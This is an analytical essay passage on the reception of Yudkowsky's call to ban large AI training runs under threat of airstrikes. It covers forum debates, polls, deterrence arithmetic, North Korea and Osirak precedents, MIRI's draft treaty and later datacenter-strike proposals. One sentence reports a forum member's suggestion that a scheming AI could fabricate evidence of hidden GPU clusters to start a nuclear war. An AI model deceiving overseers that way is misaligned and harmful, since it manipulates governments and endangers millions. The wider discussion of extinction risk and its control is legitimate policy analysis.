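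To find out how outsiders would react, one member sent the essay to four friends who had no connection with the movement, did not work on AI and lived outside the San Francisco Bay Area. One found it hard to see why an AI would want to kill everyone, but was willing to defer to experts and favoured slowing down drastically. Another found it intuitive that something powerful, poorly understood and fast-moving was dangerous, and wanted safeguards, but thought the essay overwrought and its argument full of gaps. The member acknowledged that this was an anecdote about a few clever people she had chosen herself, though most of the other participants had less evidence. When someone objected to her showing the essay to outsiders, she pointed out that TIME had a print readership of 1.6 million.

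Like the friend, a commenter on the forum LessWrong saw gaps in the essay. The commenter said that Yudkowsky asserts that AI will kill everyone and illustrates how it might, but gives no compelling argument for why it would, and found it hard to blame readers who came away unconvinced. This criticism seems to me more damaging than the one about tone, because readers can forgive an alarming demand more easily than an unsupported one.

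The essay's defenders mostly praised its candour. In the LessWrong discussion of *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, one commenter liked that Yudkowsky spelled out exactly how much he was asking for. The commenter added that many people had suspected the pause letter of being a manoeuvre by companies that were losing the race, but nobody could suspect that of a demand to shut everything down. Another commenter at first thought Yudkowsky should have written "make it illegal" and left readers to imagine the enforcement, but became less sure because politicians talk openly about the prison sentences they want for people who break their laws.

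On the Effective Altruism Forum, one member argued that nobody who puts the chance of doom at 99 per cent can honestly recommend a modest research programme. Another replied that such integrity can be dangerous, because someone whose estimate is far above that of most experts should hesitate before taking extreme action on it, however sincere the estimate. The second member conceded that Yudkowsky was only making a recommendation to governments, which would also hear from experts with less extreme estimates. This concession answers much of the objection, since arguing in a magazine leaves the decision to other people.

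Another defence was tactical, that extreme demands draw attention to a cause and make its moderates look reasonable, an effect the sociologist Doug McAdam described after the 2026 attack. The member who proposed this defence admitted that there was little evidence for it.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, published the fullest defence. He complained that the loudest critics had avoided the main question of whether Yudkowsky's prediction was true. He wrote that the ban is the "only known sane proposal" given what Yudkowsky believes. Mowshowitz is less certain of extinction than Yudkowsky. He thinks the chance is substantial and wants the largest training runs to stop, but he sees other ways things might turn out well, and there are limits to what he would sacrifice. He did not think that people who doubted the danger should support the plan.

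He would have asked for the same international agreement as Yudkowsky but left out the essay's two most quoted sentences, presumably those about airstrikes and nuclear war. He also thought Yudkowsky had been unwise to answer every hypothetical question strangers put to him afterwards, and that at least two of the answers were wrong. But he observed that boldness can succeed, citing the question at the White House, and that it is hard to predict which bold statements will get attention and which will only cause trouble.

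At the briefing, Doocy quoted the line about everyone dying and did not mention the airstrikes, which suggests that the prediction could have reached the White House even if the essay had left them out. But the controversy over the airstrikes may have brought the essay to his attention.

### Researchers and industry

Yudkowsky had written that many people inside the AI companies privately expected catastrophe. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum who worked on AI replied indignantly that developers did not share Yudkowsky's predictions and worked on AI because they expected it to do great good: "We are not the monsters that Yudkowsky makes us out to be." A colleague of Yudkowsky's responded that he knew from experience that plenty of people in the field did think AI was likely to kill everyone and kept working on it anyway.

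A third member, who often talked to staff at OpenAI and DeepMind, said they could not recall meeting anyone building advanced AI who put the chance of doom above 50 per cent, but fairly often met people who put it between 0.1 and 10 per cent. The member saw little moral difference between a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone and a 50 per cent chance. If this account is typical, Yudkowsky overstated how pessimistic his opponents were, but he was right that some of them thought their work might end in disaster and kept doing it.

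Leading researchers and executives soon gave a similar public warning. In May 2023, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, pioneers of the methods behind modern AI, also signed. The statement proposed no policy, and its signatories were not endorsing Yudkowsky's. Some on the forum had feared that his essay would make the subject disreputable, but any damage had passed within about two months.

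Other reactions were scornful. According to Mowshowitz, the economist Tyler Cowen took Yudkowsky's directness as a sign that he was not so intelligent. Mowshowitz replied that if intelligence means concealing what you believe, Cowen should think about what that implies for very intelligent machines.

The best-known reply from industry came on 6 June 2023 from Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. *Marc Andreessen, the VC who famously said software will ‘eat the world’* (Guzman, 2023) describes it as a manifesto of nearly 7,000 words telling people to stop "freaking out". Andreessen said on a podcast that he wrote it because a "hysterical freakout has arrived in Washington", according to *Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the world’* (Shin, 2023). He evidently did not think that the people warning about AI had discredited themselves with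 politicians.

In the manifesto, Andreessen (2023) dismisses the idea that software will come to life and decide to murder people, and describes AI as owned and controlled by people "like any other technology". He borrows a distinction from American Prohibition between the Baptists, who sincerely believed that alcohol was ruining society, and the bootleggers, who profited from the ban. He argues that the sincere believers in AI doom have no testable hypothesis and cannot say what would prove them wrong or how anyone would know that danger was near. He adds that they are "already calling for physical violence", the charge that Yudkowsky had tried to answer in his first addendum.

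Andreessen's point about testing is good, because any experiment that confirmed Yudkowsky's prediction would kill everyone. But his own assurance that people would stay in control of a technology that could out-think them is also untested, because they have never owned one.

### Opinion polls

The public was more supportive of a pause than the laughter in the briefing room might suggest. On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) told 20,810 American adults about the pause letter and asked whether they would support a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. Sixty-nine per cent supported a pause (41 per cent strongly and 28 per cent somewhat), and 13 per cent opposed it.

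The question included the signatories' fears but no counterargument, so YouGov ran another poll of 1,000 adult citizens a few days later, using three wordings. Support was 57 per cent when the question left out the letter, 61 per cent with the original wording, and 60 per cent with the critics' case added. In the same survey, 46 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race.

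By the autumn of 2026 the worry had, if anything, grown. In the Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, 73 per cent of Americans were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. The wording is milder than YouGov's, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but they give no sign that the public had tired of warnings. Given four options for what American AI companies should do, 30 per cent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 per cent chose to slow down. A month later, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a newer survey in which over half of American voters opposed companies building superintelligent AI at all.

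Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternatives offered. In June 2026 the AI Policy Institute, an advocacy group, asked likely voters to choose between pairs of policies. *The AI Safety Majority*, its report on the poll, found that they preferred a temporary ban to no regulation by 63 per cent to 17, but preferred mandatory safety standards to a ban on more powerful systems by 66 per cent to 21. These results suggest that most Americans want more caution than they are getting, but less than Yudkowsky asked for. The group has an interest in the result, but Quinnipiac's figures point the same way.

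None of these questions mentioned force. YouGov asked about a pause without saying how anyone would enforce it, and Quinnipiac asked only about companies in the United States. Yudkowsky's ban would require Americans to accept the bombing of a datacenter abroad and some risk of nuclear war. Support would probably fall if a pollster mentioned these terms, since 66 per cent in YouGov's second survey were concerned that nuclear weapons would end humanity, 20 points more than were concerned that AI would.

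## Whether the threat of force could make a ban work

Yudkowsky wants the threat of an airstrike to be so clear that nobody has to carry it out, because a government that knows exactly what the allies will bomb can decide not to build it.

Yudkowsky thinks vague threats are more dangerous than clear ones, and gives two examples in *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. On one historical view, Hitler read Britain's warnings about Poland himself in 1939, without professional diplomats to explain them, and mistook their polite wording for weakness. Yudkowsky adds that a similar misunderstanding may have led Saddam Hussein to invade Kuwait in 1990.

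The Polish example is weaker than Yudkowsky needs. Britain announced its guarantee to Poland publicly in March 1939 and signed a formal alliance a week before the invasion. Hitler had seen Britain and France give up part of Czechoslovakia in autumn 1938, and a common explanation is that he understood the warning but did not believe it.

The more a government hopes to gain by defying a threat, the more likely it must think the threat is to be carried out before it will comply. Suppose it expects a benefit *B* if it finishes its datacenter and a loss *L* if the allies bomb it, and it thinks they will do so with probability *s*. It is better off not building if *s* × *L* is greater than (1 − *s*) × *B*, or when *s* is greater than *B*/(*B* + *L*). If the benefit looks nine times as large as the loss, the government must think a strike is more than 90 per cent likely to be deterred. A government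 that shares Yudkowsky's fears sees no benefit in building, so it needs no threat. The threat is meant for governments that expect superhuman AI to make them powerful, and they are the hardest to deter.

A critic on LessWrong, replying to the 2026 essay, doubted that anyone would believe the threat and cited Ukraine. Ukraine gave up its nuclear warheads in 1994 in return for written assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain. Russia annexed part of the country in 2014 and invaded the rest in 2022, and no outside army came to Ukraine's defense. Another commenter answered that nobody thinks the war in Ukraine could end humanity, and that governments would do much more if they did. The 1994 assurances also never promised that anyone would fight for Ukraine, so they are a poor test of an explicit threat. But it is harder to answer the critic's general complaint that governments announce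 firm commitments and then back out of the hard part.

### North Korea and the stolen chips

Yudkowsky's example is North Korea, which he says is believed to have around 50 nuclear bombs. If it stole chips and built an unmonitored datacenter, diplomats would tell its leaders that they were terrifying the United States and China, which would destroy the datacenter with conventional weapons unless North Korea shut it down. If diplomacy failed, the two countries would strike. Yudkowsky doubts that North Korea would retaliate with nuclear weapons, since that "wouldn't end well for them". He would still accept the risk, because he doesn't think fear of one country's bombs should undo an arrangement that protects all life on Earth.

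The example suits his argument well because the United States and China are on the same side, and North Korea depends on China for most of its trade. North Korea's leaders could lose a datacenter and stay in power, but they could not expect to survive a nuclear war. This reasoning holds only if they believe that the allies want to destroy only the datacenter. MIRI tried to address this in *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Any country that used force under the treaty would have to state publicly what it was attacking and what would make it stop, and could not use the attack to change a regime or take territory.

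North Korea's history is less encouraging. In 1994 the Clinton administration considered bombing the reactor at Yongbyon, but it feared a war that would devastate Seoul and settled for a negotiated freeze. North Korea tested its first bomb in 2006. The LessWrong critic concludes that the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which North Korea had signed, deterred only countries that weren't very motivated anyway. A commenter pointed out that 21 years passed between the signature and the test, which is a long delay even compared with the 30 or so years Yudkowsky thought alignment might take. But MIRI says that a superintelligence must not get built "even once", and it acknowledges that India, Pakistan and Israel, which never joined the NPT, also acquired nuclear weapons. A ban that worked only as well as the NPT would delay superintelligence but eventually fail to prevent it.

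The allies also have to find the datacenter. Uranium enrichment needs specialised plants that give off detectable heat and radiation. The critic expects a determined country to avoid detection of its AI training by spreading it over tens of thousands of ordinary servers. A commenter doubted this, because training needs very fast connections between chips. MIRI's draft requires monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which are standard Nvidia AI chips, and it counts chips in different places as one cluster if they are linked closely enough. The draft also lets the head of a new international agency tighten the limits immediately, for up to 30 days, to keep up with better algorithms. But a country that had not signed would not report its research to that agency.

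The opposite mistake, striking a datacenter that doesn't exist or isn't dangerous, may be just as likely. A member of the Effective Altruism Forum suggested that a scheming AI could start a nuclear war by fabricating evidence of hidden GPU clusters. Ordinary error would also be enough to cause a mistaken strike. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons that did not exist. The TIME essay would have the allies act when "intelligence says" that a country is building a cluster. The standard in MIRI's draft is "credible evidence", and inspectors get access to a suspected site within 24 hours, but only members have agreed to let them in, so the allies would know least about non-members, the countries they would be most likely to bomb.

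### A nuclear power that refuses to join

The same forum member reversed the roles to show how such a threat would look to a great power. In this scenario, Xi Jinping announces that AI threatens humanity's existence and gives the United States six months to dismantle OpenAI and ban AI research, or China will bomb the datacenters of Silicon Valley. The member put the chance that the Americans would comply at under 1 per cent. They would suspect a bluff and expect that giving in once would bring more ultimatums, from China and then from others. They would probably speed up their research in the hope of defending themselves, and move their datacenters out of reach of airstrikes. When the six months ran out, China would have to back down or risk a nuclear war, and neither would reduce the danger from AI.

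The scenario leaves out an important part of Yudkowsky's proposal. The countries making the threat would have shut down their own large training runs first, so a country that complied would not fall behind them. In the scenario, Xi doesn't offer to shut down China's. The forum member acknowledged that Yudkowsky had in mind a treaty among many countries, but argued that a nuclear power outside the treaty would create the same standoff. I think that is right. An offer of equal restraint might persuade the American government to negotiate, but it is hard to imagine any American president closing datacenters because a foreign air force had set a date for bombing them.

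So force could not bring a great power into the ban. At most, it could help great powers that had already agreed to the ban keep smaller countries from breaking it. MIRI's draft treaty follows this approach. It reserves five of the 15 seats on its executive council for the permanent members of the UN Security Council, and MIRI comments that the NPT would probably have floundered without those five countries. Yudkowsky points out that the United States and the Soviet Union cooperated against the spread of nuclear weapons even though they hated each other, because both expected to suffer in a nuclear war.

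The LessWrong critic thinks this comparison fails. Both superpowers knew they would lose a nuclear war, but a government that expects to control a superintelligence may think it would win by building one first. The critic grants that this belief is probably wrong, since a misaligned superintelligence would be a catastrophe for its makers too, but says governments act on the payoffs they perceive. One commenter replied that most officials have not yet imagined a machine that could replace humanity, and would behave very differently if they did. The proposal depends on officials changing their minds in this way. If they did, much of the threat of force would be unnecessary, because countries that frightened could also impose sanctions, cut off a defiant country's chips and internet access, and spend enormous sums on alignment.

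### Expected deaths

The forum member said the airstrike policy might make sense for Yudkowsky, who considers extinction almost certain, but was a very bad idea for anyone who thinks it much less likely.

This time let *p* be the chance of extinction without the ban and *q* the chance with it. Let *n* be the chance of nuclear war that the ban adds, and *c* the share of humanity that such a war would kill. Extinction kills everyone, so the expected share of humanity killed is *p* without the ban and roughly *q* + *n* × *c* with it. The policy lowers expected deaths if

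*p* − *q* > *n* × *c*.

Suppose, as an illustration and not an estimate, that the ban cuts the chance of extinction from 0.20 to 0.10, and that a nuclear war would kill half of humanity. The ban then reduces expected deaths if it adds less than 0.20 to the chance of war. If it adds 0.05, the expected loss from war is half of that, or 0.025 of humanity, which is less than the 0.10 saved by the lower risk of extinction. If it adds 0.30, the expected loss rises to 0.15, which is more than the ban saves.

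So the policy can make sense for someone who thinks extinction is unlikely, and near-certainty of extinction isn't enough to justify it. If extinction is 99 per cent likely with or without the ban, then *p* − *q* is zero and no added risk of war is worth taking. Someone who puts the danger at 1 per cent and expects the ban to halve it could accept an added chance of war of up to 1 per cent, a limit that bombing a nuclear power would probably exceed.

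The result depends heavily on whether the threat deters anyone. Roughly, *n* is the chance that some country defies the ban multiplied by the chance that the resulting strike leads to nuclear war. If half of all such strikes led to nuclear war, a 10 per cent chance of defiance would give the 0.05 in the example, and a 60 per cent chance would give the 0.30. Two people who agree on everything about AI could still disagree about the policy because one has more faith in deterrence.

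The LessWrong critic argues that a ban some countries evaded would be worse than none. The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention and kept running a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. If cautious companies such as Anthropic obeyed a ban while authoritarian governments cheated, the ban might not lower the chance of extinction. The critic also fears that people could end up under a regime that used its AI to torture them. But the convention had no inspections, so its failure is weak evidence about a treaty built around them. Another commenter estimated that even a flawed treaty would gain a decade, because China would need that long to catch up. That seems optimistic, since the American lead is only months.

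The calculation counts only people alive when the disaster happens. Extinction would also prevent every future generation, whereas a war that killed half of humanity would leave survivors who could have children, so anyone who gives weight to future people should accept a larger *n*. The calculation also omits three reasons for a smaller *n*: the lives that more advanced AI might save, the people an airstrike would kill even if no nuclear war followed, and the chance that the ban merely postpones extinction. Nor does it address whether it is right to kill people in a country that never agreed to the rule. The forum member gave the example of countries bombing Uganda, which had signed no agreement with them, for building an AI to find a cure for a local disease.

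### The non-signatory problem and Osirak

As Yudkowsky concedes, treaties normally bind only their signatories, and a strike on anyone else would be extraordinary.

MIRI tries to get around the problem in its draft by citing the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. The draft asserts that a superintelligence built anywhere would threaten every member, who may therefore have to act pre-emptively. Except in an emergency, force would be a last resort, after measures such as sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council. But Article 51 preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", and building a datacenter is not an armed attack. Many lawyers accept self-defence against an imminent attack, but applying that to a machine that doesn't exist yet and whose builders intend no harm would be a stretch. The Security Council could authorise a strike, but any permanent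 member could veto it.

Under the draft, members also promise not to treat a justified strike as aggression. That could stop members from fighting one another over a strike, but it does not restrain the country under attack, which has made no such promise.

Yudkowsky's precedent is Israel's June 1981 raid, which destroyed the Osirak reactor near Baghdad. Israel feared that Iraq would use the reactor to make nuclear weapons. The UN Security Council, including the United States, unanimously condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections of the reactor, and Israel had done neither. The raid is therefore a precedent for attacking a threatening facility, but not for enforcing a treaty against a country that hasn't signed it.

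People also disagree about whether the raid worked. Its defenders say that Iraq still had no bomb when it invaded Kuwait nine years later. The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, drawing on Iraqi sources, argued in 2011 that Saddam Hussein had no organised weapons programme before the raid and started a secret one because of it. If that is right, bombing a datacenter could similarly persuade its owner to build the next one underground.

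MIRI's precedents for its draft include the Stuxnet computer worm, which wrecked Iranian centrifuges in 2010, the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025, and the American and British bombing of Iraq in 1998. MIRI doesn't mention Osirak. The cases it cites show that governments will use force to stop a weapons programme, with or without the Security Council's approval. But Iran and Iraq both belonged to the NPT, and neither had a nuclear weapon to retaliate with. India, Pakistan and Israel stayed outside the treaty and built nuclear weapons, and nobody bombed their reactors to stop them. There is no close precedent for the strike Yudkowsky proposed, and still less for one on a nuclear power.

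### Later proposals

Other writers have since proposed using force against datacenters, for quite different purposes. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the technology executive Alexandr Wang described a standoff they call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. As Delaney summarises it in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, great powers will fear for their survival if a rival is about to build a superintelligence alone, and will stop that rival with cyberattacks or even strikes on its computing and energy infrastructure. Jacob Stokes, a former Obama White House official, considered strikes on China in *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people at a wide variety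 of tasks.

| Proposal | Aim | Trigger | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's TIME essay | Stop everyone, including the enforcers, from building superhuman AI | A country outside the agreement builds a GPU cluster | The rogue datacenter |
| *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* | The same | Credible evidence that anyone, member or not, is working towards superintelligence in breach of the limits | AI hardware and the facilities that support it |
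| *Superintelligence Strategy* | Stop any one state from dominating the others | A rival makes a bid for dominance through AI | The rival's training runs, datacenters and power supply |
| CNAS | Keep China from gaining an advantage through AGI | China is close to AGI or has it | Chinese AGI systems and datacenters |

MIRI has kept Yudkowsky's aim but added much of what his essay lacked, including a condition for ending the ban. In November 2025 its researchers published a longer agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), intended to last until AI development can proceed without the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse. The tone has softened too. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME that the most likely result of building superhuman AI with present methods was the death of literally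 everyone, whereas MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agreement calls the most likely result "catastrophe".

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's strategy needs no treaty, because they expect each power to sabotage its rivals out of self-interest. They think the AI superpowers are already in this position. If they are right, the risk of war over datacenters exists even without a ban, so a ban would add less risk than the calculation above suggests. Like Yudkowsky, they insist on clarity. *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a summary of the strategy, recommends that countries explain in advance how they would escalate, build datacenters far from cities, and let rivals see into them. These measures would keep datacenters easy to hit while putting fewer civilians in danger. But sabotaging whoever is ahead would not necessarily stop AI from advancing. Rivals could approach superintelligence together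 if each stayed just short of provoking an attack.

Stokes's purpose is almost the opposite of Yudkowsky's. He recommends that the American government rehearse when and how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI, and prepare to steal the technology if China gets it first. Press coverage focused on bombing, as in The Star's *US urged to consider military strikes to stop China achieving AGI first* (2026). *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that Stokes also discusses sabotage and cyberattacks, and observes that conventional munitions can destroy datacenters. He acknowledges that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed. William Hartung, an arms analyst in Washington, said that striking Chinese datacenters over what China might do with them would be "the height of recklessness".

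Proposals like this make Yudkowsky's plan harder to carry out. He wanted China to see that the United States was not seeking an advantage. Chinese officials who have read that American strategists might bomb their datacenters to win a race have good reason to suspect the same motive behind a treaty enforced by airstrikes.

Armies have begun attacking datacenters, though for ordinary military reasons rather than to enforce a limit on AI. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon datacenters in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain during its conflict with the United States. *Why Data Centers Have Become Military Targets* (Hall 2026) also reports attacks in Russia and Ukraine. The attacks show that an airstrike on a datacenter is a real possibility, but they took place in wars that were already under way, so they are little evidence of how a nuclear power at peace would respond to one. They also give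 every government a reason to protect its datacenters better, which would make a conventional strike less likely to succeed.

There is no treaty to enforce yet. In the United States, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026, but Congress has not passed it. Even if it did, the law could not by itself stop a datacenter abroad. Yudkowsky raised the same objection when the sponsors of an earlier proposal, a national ban on new datacenters, asked his opinion. They later added a rule against exporting GPUs to countries without similar regulations, which would put pressure on those countries without an airstrike.
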